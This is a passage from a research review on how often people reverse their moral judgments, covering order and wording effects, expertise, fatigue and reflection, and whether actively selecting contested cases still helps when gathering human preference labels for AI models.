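Reversals are about as common on a very different kind of moral question. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) studied sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing one person's death. In one, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. They had 288 people rate six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". After another six to eight days, 241 of these people rated the dilemmas a third time.

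Between the first two rounds, an average of 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, ranging from 8% for the surgeon case to 20% for a case about diverting poisonous gas. Those ratings moved by 3.6 points on average, more than half the length of the scale. Over half of the participants reversed their judgment on at least one dilemma.

The correlation between first and second ratings averaged 0.66. For yes-or-no answers to a single case, this test-retest correlation equals the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between people, so it would be about 0.56 for the kidney pair S2C1. The correlation is a poor way to compare contested cases with clear ones, though. On the easy kidney pair, where 99% of answers favoured the same patient, it would be close to zero because the few contrary answers came almost entirely from wavering. The surgeon dilemma may be a milder example,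 since it had the fewest reversals but a below-average correlation of 0.61, presumably because most people gave similar ratings.

Helzer and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.66 in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), where 122 adults judged five dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe their own result as a replication, but the match between the two figures is partly a coincidence, because Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average answer across all five dilemmas, and an average should be steadier than a rating of one dilemma.

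People change their answers to general moral questions as well as to difficult dilemmas. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that ratings of dilemmas were about as stable as ratings of general moral statements from two questionnaires. Rehren had expected the dilemma ratings to be less stable.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also tested whether people had changed their minds for a reason. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these people accounted for about 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. People who had reversed once had about five times the odds of reversing again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude from this that the changes generally didn't last.

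The choice model provides a benchmark for that conclusion. If a person says yes with a fixed probability P each time, "yes, then no" and "no, then yes" are equally likely. The third answer reverses the second with probability P after "yes, then no" and 1 − P after "no, then yes", which averages to one half whatever P is. So half of all reversals should be followed by another on the next answer if people are only wavering, and almost none should be if they have changed their minds for good.

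Together, the fivefold odds and the overall reversal rates imply that about a third of the people who reversed between the first two rounds reversed again. The estimate is rough because the odds come from a model that adjusts for differences between participants and dilemmas, and because some people moved to the midpoint instead of reversing. It suggests that most reversals were wavering, but that a minority may have been lasting changes of mind.

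### Steady tendencies and unsteady verdicts

People can be inconsistent about single cases and still have consistent moral outlooks. Luke and Gawronski (2021), whose results appear in the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, tested 195 people twice, a month apart. The dilemmas varied whether acting would do more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbade or required acting. They estimated each person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms, and general preference for doing nothing. The two sensitivities were very stable, with test-retest correlations of 0.81 for consequences and 0.84 for norms. The correlation for the preference for doing nothing was only 0.41, partly because the dilemmas measured it less reliably.

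These tendencies are steadier than single verdicts because each score combines many answers, which cancels out much of the noise. Suppose one rater approves of sacrificing someone in 70% of dilemmas and another in 40%, with chance deciding each answer. If asked about the same dilemma twice, the first rater would give different answers 42% of the time, and the second 48%. If a developer compares the two raters on one dilemma, they will agree 46% of the time, and 12% of the time only the second will approve. But if the developer compares them on 40 dilemmas, the first rater will approve of more sacrifices than the second in over 99% of such comparisons.

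A developer can therefore learn how much weight a rater gives to waiting time from many answers, even if each answer is unreliable. But knowing the weights doesn't settle a case in which they make the options almost equal.

The weights also vary somewhat from day to day. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, predictions from models of the same person matched 79.6% of the time. To measure how much of the mismatch came from having only 60 answers per session, the researchers repeated the exercise with simulated answers that always followed one fixed rule. Those models' predictions matched 88.6% of the time. The 9-point difference suggests that the way people decided changed between sessions.

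Models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time, only slightly less often than models of single sessions from the same person. A fair comparison would probably show a larger gap, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less error from small samples than the single-session models did.

### Cases that an algorithm picks

These studies may understate how often raters reverse themselves. Keswani and colleagues analysed only 29% of their participants, and those who keep coming back are probably more conscientious than those who drop out. Boerstler and colleagues recruited only people with approval ratings of at least 98% on earlier online tasks. Some participants may also have recognised a repeated pair and repeated their earlier answer from memory.

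However, all the patients were fictional, and nearly all the participants were lay people with nothing at stake. Doctors who allocate organs might change their answers less often. Luttrell and Togans (2021) tracked attitudes to 19 topics across five studies and found that people's attitudes were more stable when they saw those attitudes as moral, even after accounting for how certain people were and how important they found the topic. The strength of this effect varied by topic. A rater who regards kidney allocation as a serious moral question may therefore change answers less than one who regards it as a paid task.

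Only four repeated kidney pairs in the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues really divided people, and none of the studies let an algorithm choose which cases to repeat. A case that divides a group isn't necessarily close for each person in it. In Study Two, between 15 and 23 participants never changed their answer on a given contested pair. An algorithm that modelled each rater separately would give those people other pairs that their own weights left almost level, and would probably find more instability than the 12% to 14% that Boerstler and colleagues measured. An algorithm with one model for the whole population would pick cases more like those in the two studies. Selection by change could find far fewer reversals if a large revision brought up settled cases.

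A direct test would compare moral cases chosen by several selection rules with a random sample from the same pool. New raters, whose answers the algorithms had not used, would judge each case twice, at least a week apart, without knowing how it was selected. Telling a reversal rate of 20% from one of 30% takes about 290 repeated judgments per group, if they are independent. At 8.5 seconds an answer, two groups would take raters less than three hours in total. The judgments should cover many cases, because six or so can't represent everything an algorithm might select.

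To separate learning from noise, researchers would need some raters to judge the same cases about ten times over several weeks, so that they could tell a lasting change from wavering. They could then show the raters their conflicting answers and ask which one they stood by, and why. The explanations alone wouldn't be enough, because people are often wrong about why they changed their minds. But if a rater endorsed the later answer, gave a reason for it and followed that reason in new cases where it applied, that would be good evidence of learning.

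## Effects of question order, framing, fatigue and reflection

When people answer the same question more than once, changes in their answers largely cancel out across a group. Changing the wording, or the case people judge just before, can instead shift many answers in the same direction. Experiments have found both patterns, sometimes in the same data, and thinking for longer doesn't reliably prevent the shifts caused by wording or order.

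### Which answers depend on the previous case

Most experiments on question order use trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. In the switch case, a person can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push someone off a bridge into its path. People tend to accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing someone.

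Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people series of dilemmas ordered from the most acceptable act to the least, or the reverse. Order affected the answers when all the dilemmas in a series were of the same kind, but had no major effect in two series that mixed different kinds. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalyzed the same data one dilemma at a time and found an effect in all three series. In one of the mixed series, average agreement with diverting the trolley, on a scale from −5 to +5, was 2.9 among people who judged that case first and 1.5 among people who had just judged two ways of killing a healthy person to save five dying ones. Ratings of the two killings hardly changed with order. Order accounted for 7% of the variation in ratings of diverting the trolley in this series,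 and 13% in the series of only trolley problems.

Planned comparisons are stronger evidence than ones researchers choose after seeing the data, so Wiegmann and colleagues' own experiment matters more. Fifty people judged five cases in which a man called Karl could save three railway workers by causing one stranger's death. Half began with the least acceptable act, pushing someone off a bridge, and ended with the most acceptable, diverting the train with a switch. The other half saw them in reverse order. A separate group of 100 students judged one case each. The table shows the share who disagreed with acting.

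| Case | Judged alone | Most acceptable first | Least acceptable first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Trapdoor | 40% | 52% | 80% |
| Redirect | 30% | 40% | 72% |
| Run over | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Switch | 15% | 32% | 68% |

Judging the four more acceptable cases first did not make people more willing to accept pushing, but people who started with the push judged every other case much more harshly. Tiredness can't explain this, because the redirect case came third in both orders and opposition to it still differed by 32 points. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people who forbid an act look for a reason, such as a rule against killing innocent people, and then apply it to later cases, whereas permitting an act calls for no reason. The experiment didn't test that explanation. With only 25 people per order, the true shift on the switch case could be anywhere from about 10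 to 62 points.

### Whether experts are steadier

If order effects came from inexperience, a developer could avoid them by hiring experts. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, some philosophers have defended their own judgments this way, arguing that results from lay people don't carry over to trained philosophers and that anyone who thinks they do has to show it.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in philosophers, other academics and non-academics. One pair of cases compared taking a life vest from a drowning person with failing to hand over one's own. According to Demaree-Cotton's table, reversing the order changed the share who judged the two equally good or bad from 44% to 33% among non-academics, from 38% to 25% among philosophers, and from 38% to 17% among ethicists with doctorates.

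In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, published three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the test under conditions meant to help the experts. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two cases on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad): the switch case, and either the footbridge case or a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. The average rating for diverting the trolley was 3.2 when that case came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift of 0.62 standard deviations. The share who rated diverting and pushing the same rose from 24% to 45% when the push came first. Philosophers' ratings shifted about as much as everyone else's.

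Ratings of pushing also shifted, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. The difference is only 0.18 standard deviations, but it means Demaree-Cotton goes too far in calling the footbridge case unaffected by order. An experiment with 25 people per order, like the one by Wiegmann and colleagues, would detect a shift that small only about one time in ten.

Among the philosophers, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise on it. Neither group showed smaller order effects. Among specialists in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally in one order and 56% did in the other. That gap was larger than among other philosophers, though the difference may be due to chance. The subgroups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit from expertise. Still, a developer can't safely rely on people's own reports to identify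 raters with stable views.

The evidence that order also affects people's principles is weaker. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had judged the side-effect cases first, and 46% if they had judged the other cases first. In the later experiment, the figures were 59% and 62%. Principles may therefore be steadier than verdicts on the cases they cover, which would help a developer who hopes to support labels with principles.

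### How much wording matters

Wording can change answers more than question order does. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers and non-philosophers to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options gave the number of people who would be saved, and 79% chose it when the options gave the number who would die. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%.

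The two wordings may not mean exactly the same thing, because "200 people will be saved" can mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains the result. If it did, the wordings should have had the same effect whenever they appeared, but the gap narrowed among people who had just answered a similar question in the opposite wording.

Demaree-Cotton responds to arguments based on such effects by estimating how many judgments stay the same. In a table of 30 statistically significant order and wording effects from seven studies, the share of people giving a particular answer changed by an average of 20 percentage points, so about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. Including the table's 12 non-significant comparisons at face value raises this figure to about 84%. The objection from McDonald and colleagues still applies, because these are net changes and more people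 may have switched answers in opposite directions.

The table also leaves out experiments that asked people what they would choose, or what someone should do, without making clear that the question was about morality. This excludes the disease case, which produced one of the largest shifts. But "Which patient should get the kidney?" can also be read as a practical question, so the excluded experiments may be a better guide to kidney labels than the ones in the table.

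An answer can also depend on several irrelevant features at once. If three features each independently had a 20% chance of deciding an answer, only 51% of answers would depend on none of them. Demaree-Cotton raises this possibility but knew of no experiments that had combined framing effects on moral judgments. The average also doesn't show whether the same fifth of people are always swayed or everyone is swayed a fifth of the time. Only in the first case could a developer find and exclude the people affected.

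### Whether the average applies to selected cases

Demaree-Cotton expects framing to matter less for everyday moral questions than for the dilemmas in the table, because research outside ethics has found smaller framing effects on strongly held attitudes. By the same reasoning, framing should matter more where attitudes are weak, as they may be on many of the cases that active selection picks.

An even split doesn't by itself show that attitudes are weak. The table shows three invented populations that each start at 50% yes. A new wording then adds 0.5 to everyone's log-odds of saying yes.

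| Population | Each person's chance of yes before | Share of yes after |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly firm | 98% for half, 2% for half | 51% |
| Leaning | 80% for half, 20% for half | 58% |
| Wavering | 50% for everyone | 62% |

The same wording moves the wavering population by 12 points and the nearly firm one by 1. So a developer can better identify which contested cases are vulnerable to wording by asking the same people twice than by looking at the size of the majority.

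Wiegmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Lanteri and colleagues in which 94% of people accepted diverting the trolley if they judged that case first, and 78% if they judged it after the footbridge case. Acceptance of pushing someone off the footbridge was 46% in one order and 48% in the other. Although people were split almost evenly on pushing, order barely affected their judgments, probably because many on each side held firm views. Even a large majority therefore doesn't guarantee that a case will resist order effects, if the case before it gives people a reason to change their minds.

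Active selection may lead to order effects. Cases near the same decision boundary often involve the same trade-off, so a rater who receives a batch of them judges similar cases in a row. Petrinovich and O'Neill found the clearest order effect in a series of similar dilemmas, and Wiegmann and colleagues attribute the unusual size of the effect they found to the small differences between neighbouring cases. If raters answer the first case in a batch with a firm no, they may carry that answer over to the rest.

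### Rewording harmful requests

The experiments of Ghafouri and colleagues are closer to the work raters do for AI developers. In PluriHarms, one of their two datasets, 100 people rated how harmful prompts to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. A person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

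| Subject of the pair | Average rating of each wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

On the app prompts, more than a fifth of raters changed their rating by a large amount, but the changes cancelled out and the average moved by only 1 point, as the noise view predicts. On the reactor prompts, a similar share of raters made large changes, but the average fell by 15 points. Averaging over more people would not have removed that fall.

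Three pairs are too few to show which pattern is more common. A single researcher also decided which prompts were equivalent, and that decision is open to dispute. One Goldman Sachs prompt asks about senior executives in general, while the other asks about the current chief executive. One app prompt specifies that nobody will exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so we also can't tell how many of the large differences would have occurred without any change of wording.

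The other dataset, PRISM, does contain repeated ratings of identical exchanges with a chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points, and by 35 on average. But 18 of these were greetings and other routine exchanges, and only four concerned questions of value, so they provide little evidence about moral judgments.

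Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency pushes results in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. However, the researchers measured consistency across different prompts on the same theme, not by asking people the same thing twice. They divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected if they drew the same number of that person's ratings at random.

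Suppose one rater scores five prompts about weapons at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, based on how dangerous each request is, and another scores all five at 90. If their ratings vary equally overall, the first rater counts as less consistent, even if both would repeat every score exactly a week later. The 13-point gap may therefore exist because people who distinguish more finely between requests are more lenient, which is no reason to exclude them.

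The same problem affects the finding, from simulations that draw five raters for each prompt, that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The paper's appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half of raters remains and 11 when only the less consistent half does. If 18.6% is the total of the two, filtering out the inconsistent raters flips only about 11% of verdicts, which would still matter to a developer who filters raters this way. Developers couldn't screen raters in advance by age, education, politics or the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues checked, because these explained almost none of the variation in the paper's measure.

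### Fatigue and position in a session

The evidence on fatigue is much weaker. None of these experiments varied how long people worked, so they can't show whether the hundredth moral judgment in a session is worse than the tenth.

How fatigue would affect labels depends on how it changes raters' judgments. If tired raters only become more erratic, reliability falls most in clear cases. In the choice model, someone whose preference is twice the size of the noise picks the favoured patient 88% of the time. Doubling the noise lowers this to 73%, but an evenly balanced case stays at 50%.

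If tired raters instead ignore some of the features, close cases can shift in one direction. In the close kidney case from earlier, Patient A had fewer years to gain but had waited longer, for a total of −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2. With the noise set to 1, a rater would choose A 45% of the time. That would rise to 69% if the rater ignored years gained, leaving only the +0.8, and fall to 27% if the rater ignored waiting time.

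Evidence from other labelling work is more about the order of items than about fatigue. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators scored 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One annotator later said that after several subjective texts in a row they might have started looking for signs of objectivity, and so scored the next text lower than they otherwise would have. This is the reverse of the trolley pattern, in which people carried a harsh verdict over to the next case. One person's recollection is weak evidence, but the paper cites studies that found sequence effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech. Since a previous case can push the next answer either way, a developer can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

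In the Estonian project, two of the annotators also rescored 250 texts after four months. On 220 of these, one annotator's original score had been more than 50 points from the average of the other two, while scores on the remaining 30 had been closer. Scores changed more on the 220. Across all 250 texts, the correlation between the two annotators' scores rose from below 0.25 to 0.68, although they had not discussed the texts.

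Part of that rise is regression to the mean. The texts with the most divergent scores will include many on which someone happened to give an unusual score, which seldom happens twice on the same text. Moral cases that an algorithm picks because their recorded labels conflict will therefore tend to look less contested when people relabel them, even if nobody has learned anything.

Active selection also makes fatigue harder to detect. If the algorithm selects closer cases as a session goes on, the answers will become less stable whether or not the raters are tired.

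### Thinking longer and talking it over

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether reflection helps. They told half their participants to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This half spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for the other half.

Reflection changed some answers. Of those who had to reflect, 39% rated the two trolley cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. But order and wording influenced both groups about equally. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from reflection. By a rough calculation, it had about an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if reflection halved the effect of order on whether people rated the two cases equally, but only about a 20% chance if reflection reduced that effect by a quarter. The 49 extra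 seconds of reflection were also far less than Rawls had in mind.

Zaller and Feldman's theory suggests why a little more thought may not help. In the earlier example, a rater had six considerations in favour of what the nurse did and four against, and each of two wordings made a different side's considerations twice as likely to come to mind. The table shows the chance that this rater says yes after thinking of more considerations.

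| Considerations that come to mind | "Spare the family" | "Lie to the family" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 43% |
| 3 | 85% | 41% |
| 5 | 92% | 44% |
| 7 | 97% | 53% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

As the rater thinks of more considerations, the gap between the wordings grows from 32 points to 48 before it closes. Wording skews which considerations come to mind, and a larger sample of them reflects that skew more reliably, until the rater has thought of nearly all of them. Under the "spare the family" wording, the chance that two separate answers differ falls from 38% with one consideration to 15% with five. A developer who saw only this drop would think that reflection had worked, even though the wording now had more influence on the answers.

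Discussion with other raters could raise considerations that someone has missed. It should settle disagreements in which one person misread the case or overlooked a fact. It is less likely to settle those in which people understand the case the same way but give different weight to honesty and suffering.

Raters can also agree because they defer to a confident speaker, and this looks the same as agreement reached in other ways. A similar problem arises when an AI model suggests labels. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) had 18 people label ambiguous videos, half of them with suggestions from a model. The suggestions cut the average labeling time by 23% and made the annotators more consistent with one another. The variety of labels hardly changed, so the extra agreement seems to have been mostly about when events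 began and ended. But Gutiérrez and colleagues caution that the suggestions may have influenced the labels in subtler ways.

A fair test of discussion needs a comparison group that relabels the same cases without talking, because the Estonian annotators moved much closer to agreement without any discussion. Raters should also give their final answers in private, some days later, on a reworded version of the case. Those who had only gone along with the group would then be less likely to repeat the group's answer.

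### An experiment on selected and unselected cases

To find out how these effects influence active selection, researchers could use several selection rules to choose moral cases from a large pool, and draw others from it at random. For every judgment, they would randomly assign the wording, the position in the session and the preceding case, which would be either an act nearly everyone condemns or one nearly everyone accepts. They would also randomly assign some raters to short sessions and others to long ones, and ask some to reflect before answering.

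The wordings could include only versions that people on both sides of the issue accept as fair descriptions. Some raters should also judge the same case twice with nothing changed, which would provide the baseline missing from PluriHarms.

Suppose a change of wording moves the share of yes answers by 12 points on selected cases and 4 points on the others. Researchers would need at most about 1,225 judgments for each combination of wording and type of case, or 4,900 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that 8-point difference. At the kidney study's pace of 8.5 seconds per answer, this would take raters less than 12 hours in total, though longer cases would take more time. Researchers would also randomize order and position, so the same judgments would test those effects too. The calculation assumes independent judgments, so the judgments should come from many raters and cover many cases.

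If people often reverse themselves on selected cases but the assigned changes barely move the group's answer, collecting more answers will reveal whatever leaning people have, as the noise view holds. If people instead give the same answers across wordings and orders, that would support the perspectivists, because the split would reflect lasting differences between people. But if wording or the previous case shifts answers on selected cases much more than on the others, the majority on a selected case depends partly on how the developer asked, and a survey that asks everyone the same way would not reveal that dependence.

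## Whether choosing contested cases still improves a model

Active selection is worth using only if a model learns more from the chosen cases than from the same number of random cases. It usually does when the answers are correct and stable, but when raters might not repeat their answers, the advantage depends on what makes those answers unstable.

### Simulated raters with known preferences

Keswani and colleagues tested this on simulated raters in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. Because a program generated the answers, the researchers could compare what each method learned with the raters' actual preferences. Each simulated rater had a random weight between −1 and 1 for every feature and chose the option with the higher weighted total. The options had between 3 and 15 features, each scored from 1 to 10, and the raters answered between 5 and 50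 comparisons. A linear model estimated the weights from those answers. The researchers measured how often it matched the rater on 1,000 new comparisons and averaged the results over 50 raters.

They compared random choice with two active methods. One picks the comparison closest to the model's decision boundary, which in a linear model amounts to uncertainty sampling. The other is BALD. When raters had fixed linear preferences and made no errors, both active methods beat random choice in every setting. The table shows the results when answers were less reliable.

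| Source of instability | BALD against random choice | Boundary method against random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to each answer | Better, even with a lot of noise | Better with a little noise, similar with a lot |
| Weights that vary with each answer | Similar at almost every noise level | Similar at almost every noise level |
| One change of preference, 5 features | Usually overtakes it again | Recovers more slowly |
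| One late change of preference, 10 features | Similar or worse | Similar or worse |

The active methods' advantage also shrank when the model could not represent the rater's preferences. Some simulated raters followed if-then rules, for example caring whether a patient was over 50 but not about the exact age. With few features, neither active method did better than random choice on these raters, and with many features, BALD did only slightly better after 30 comparisons.

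### Why the source of the noise matters

BALD assumes that a rater weighs the options accurately and that noise of a fixed size then affects the answer. The simulation with noisy answers fits that assumption, and BALD can use it by selecting pairs with large differences.

Suppose a model has the correct weight for how much a rater values each year of life gained, 0.10, but the rater's weight for each year of waiting could be either 0.20 or 0.30. Patient A would gain 10 fewer years than Patient B and has waited 4 years longer. A's score minus B's is −0.2 if the waiting weight is 0.20 and +0.2 if it is 0.30. Doubling both differences between the patients changes these values to −0.4 and +0.4. The table shows how often the rater's answer would indicate the right weight if the noise in the original pair has a standard deviation of 0.4.

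| Source of noise | Original pair | Pair with doubled differences |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the answer | 69% | 84% |
| Weights that vary | 69% | 69% |

If the noise affects only the answer, it stays the same size when the total doubles, so one answer shifts the odds between the two weights by a factor of 5.3 instead of 2.2. Random choice seldom produces a pair with such large but nearly balanced differences, so selecting for one gives BALD an advantage. But if the weights vary, the noise doubles too, and the pair with larger differences is no more informative.

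This probably explains only part of the result, because the two simulations did not use equal amounts of noise. At the same setting, varying weights disturb the total about four times as much as answer noise does, since each weight is multiplied by a feature difference, typically about 4 points. BALD still beat random choice with answer noise set to 2, but that noise disturbs the total only about half as much as varying weights do at a setting of 1. A fairer comparison would match the simulated raters on how often they reversed themselves.

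The kidney studies suggest that people have both problems, since they reverse more often on close pairs and their weights seem to shift between sessions. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking people about the same pair several times, both in its original form and with every difference doubled. In the example above, the reversal rate would fall from 43% to 27% if the noise affected only the answer, and stay at 43% if only the weights varied. This assumes that the tenth year of waiting counts as much as the first.

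A lasting change of preference causes a different problem. Keswani and colleagues simulated raters who dropped all but one feature, took up new features, or switched to unrelated weights partway through. With 5 features, BALD overtook random choice within about 20 comparisons on average, even after a switch to unrelated weights. With 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, the active methods often did no better than random choice for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. Smaller changes did less damage, and both active methods recovered well when raters narrowed their attention to four features instead of one.

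Active methods recover slowly when a rater's preferences change because they use earlier answers to choose later questions. They keep selecting trade-offs that were close under the old weights, while the model is fitted to old and new answers together. Random questions don't depend on the old answers, although the model is still fitted to both. A developer could count older answers less, but would first need to know that the rater's preferences had changed and weren't just wavering.

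Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which people answer both actively and randomly chosen comparisons. Their results show how active selection can fail but don't measure how often it does with people.

### How many labels a noisy boundary requires

Learning theory describes more generally how noise near the boundary affects active selection. Cases can be placed along a line, for example by how much longer Patient A has waited than Patient B, with the boundary where answers split evenly. If g is the gap between a case's share of yes answers and 50%, halving g quadruples the number of labels needed to establish which answer has the majority, as with the kidney majorities earlier.

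Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, describe how the gap shrinks near the boundary with a number κ (kappa), which is at least 1:

g ≈ constant × (distance from the boundary)^(κ − 1)

When κ is 1, the share of yes answers jumps at the boundary, so even the closest cases have a clear majority. When κ is 2, the share crosses 50% in a straight line. When κ is higher, the share flattens out around 50%, so labels are close to random for a wide range of cases near the boundary.

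Their results show how fast the best possible methods can reduce excess error, meaning errors beyond those the best rule would make. The table shows the factor by which the number of labels must grow to cut excess error to a tenth when there is a single boundary point to find.

| κ | Active selection | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fixed number of extra labels | 10 times |
| 2 | 10 times | 32 times |
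| 3 | 22 times | 46 times |
| 5 | 40 times | 63 times |
| Very large | 100 times | 100 times |

The choice model from earlier sections has a κ of 2, because its curve is nearly straight where it crosses 50%. So if raters waver as that model predicts, active selection should keep a large advantage even though labels near the boundary are noisy. Castro and Nowak also consider 2 the most likely value in practice, since measurement errors tend to smooth out sudden jumps.

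These limits apply to ideal methods, and existing ones can do much worse. Castro and Nowak note that many active methods do well with a few labels but then perform worse than random choice as the number of labels grows, apparently because the earliest labels mislead them.

Choosing contested cases is less promising if answers are tied over a whole range of cases, as they might be when two patients are on a par. In *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning*, Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao (2021) study learners that assume only that similar cases get similar answers. They prove that if ties are possible and cases are spread fairly evenly, no method of actively choosing cases can guarantee a better rate of improvement than choosing them at random. Active choice can still save a constant proportion of the labels.

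A learner can stop collecting labels for a case once the majority is clear, but it needs an enormous number of labels to distinguish an even split from a 50.1% majority. Kpotufe and colleagues find that active selection keeps more of an advantage when cases are unevenly spread, because random selection may then miss much of the boundary.

### Letting the model or the rater be unsure

A model can avoid wasting labels on ties if it is allowed to give no verdict. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, designed an algorithm that keeps a range of plausible yes shares for every case and stops asking when the range is narrow enough. With a margin of 5 points around 50%, it would treat three cases as follows:

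- If the range is 47% to 53%, it abstains and asks for no more labels.
- If the range is 55% to 80%, it answers yes and asks for no more labels.
- If the range is 40% to 70%, it asks for another label.

Zhu and Nowak prove that with a fixed margin, the number of labels needed grows very slowly as the developer demands greater accuracy. Narrowing the margin from 5 points to 1, however, takes about 25 times as many labels. They also construct problems in which a learner that keeps asking about every uncertain case uses too many of its labels on ties and makes avoidable errors elsewhere.

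Their proof makes a stronger assumption than the one by Kpotufe and colleagues. It requires the true shares to fit a known family of models, such as linear ones, though an extension allows small departures. Their measure of error also treats either verdict on a tie as nearly harmless, since each would match about half the answers. That is reasonable for predicting answers, but someone still has to decide which patient gets the kidney. An abstention also doesn't show whether raters are wavering or firmly divided.

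Raters can also be allowed to say "unsure". *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) shows that this can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose that near the boundary, one rater always answers but is right only 55% of the time, while another says "unsure" 90% of the time but is right whenever they do answer. By the two-standard-error rule used earlier, establishing the right side takes about 400 answers from the first rater. It takes only one definite answer from the second, and 29 questions give a 95% chance of getting one.

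At half the distance from the boundary, the first rater would be right 52.5% of the time and the second would say "unsure" 95% of the time. The first rater would then need about 1,600 questions and the second 59. Halving the distance quadruples the number of questions for the rater who guesses, but only doubles it for the one who says "unsure".

The unsure answers can also show where the boundary is. The algorithm by Yan and colleagues asks about cases a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way along the range that might contain the boundary. If "unsure" is significantly more common at the midpoint than at the quarter point, the boundary must be closer to the midpoint, so the algorithm discards the first quarter of the range and repeats the process on the rest.

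"Unsure" answers help locate a moral boundary only if raters give them more often as cases get closer to it. If raters say "unsure" 68% of the time across a range of cases, developers can't tell from those answers where in that range the boundary lies. A rater who says "unsure" to avoid thinking could produce a flat rate like this. Developers can check for this by including some easy cases, on which "unsure" should be rare.

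### Experiments with people's labels

The experiments closest to the moral case, from 2023 and 2024, used datasets in which people had already labelled every item. The algorithm revealed the labels a few at a time, as if it were buying them.

In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) tested the method by Baumler and colleagues described earlier, which looks for cases where the model's uncertainty differs from the expected disagreement between raters. They report that the method improved on training without active selection.

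Wang and Plank themselves used two hate-speech datasets. One had 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, each labelled by the same six people, and the other had 27,665 social media posts, each labelled by at least three of 18 people. Their model had a separate output for each rater. Performance levelled off after the model had seen about 30% of the labels. In one example, a rule that selected cases where the outputs disagreed reached an F1 score of 52.3, compared with 55.8 after training on everything. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)

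A random 30% of the labels might have done as well, so the saving doesn't show that selection helped. On the larger dataset, no selection rule did obviously better or worse than random choice at predicting the majority label. On the Brexit tweets, a rule based on the group's combined uncertainty was best at predicting the majority, but random choice was slightly better at teaching the model which tweets divided people. Wang and Plank also leave open whether the model's uncertainty would match disagreement in a new group of raters, which a developer collecting fresh judgments needs to know.

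van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, included a dataset called DICES, in which 172 people judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe. Each of its 990 conversations had about 73 labels. They also used tweets labelled for moral themes such as care, and social media comments labelled for dehumanising language. The table compares random choice with uncertainty sampling when the algorithm bought every available label on each chosen item. Distribution error is the Jensen–Shannon divergence described earlier, so lower is better.

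| Dataset | Selection | Majority-label F1 | Distribution error | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Random | 59.1 | 0.112 | 0.1% |
| DICES | Uncertainty | 46.2 | 0.110 | 0.1% |
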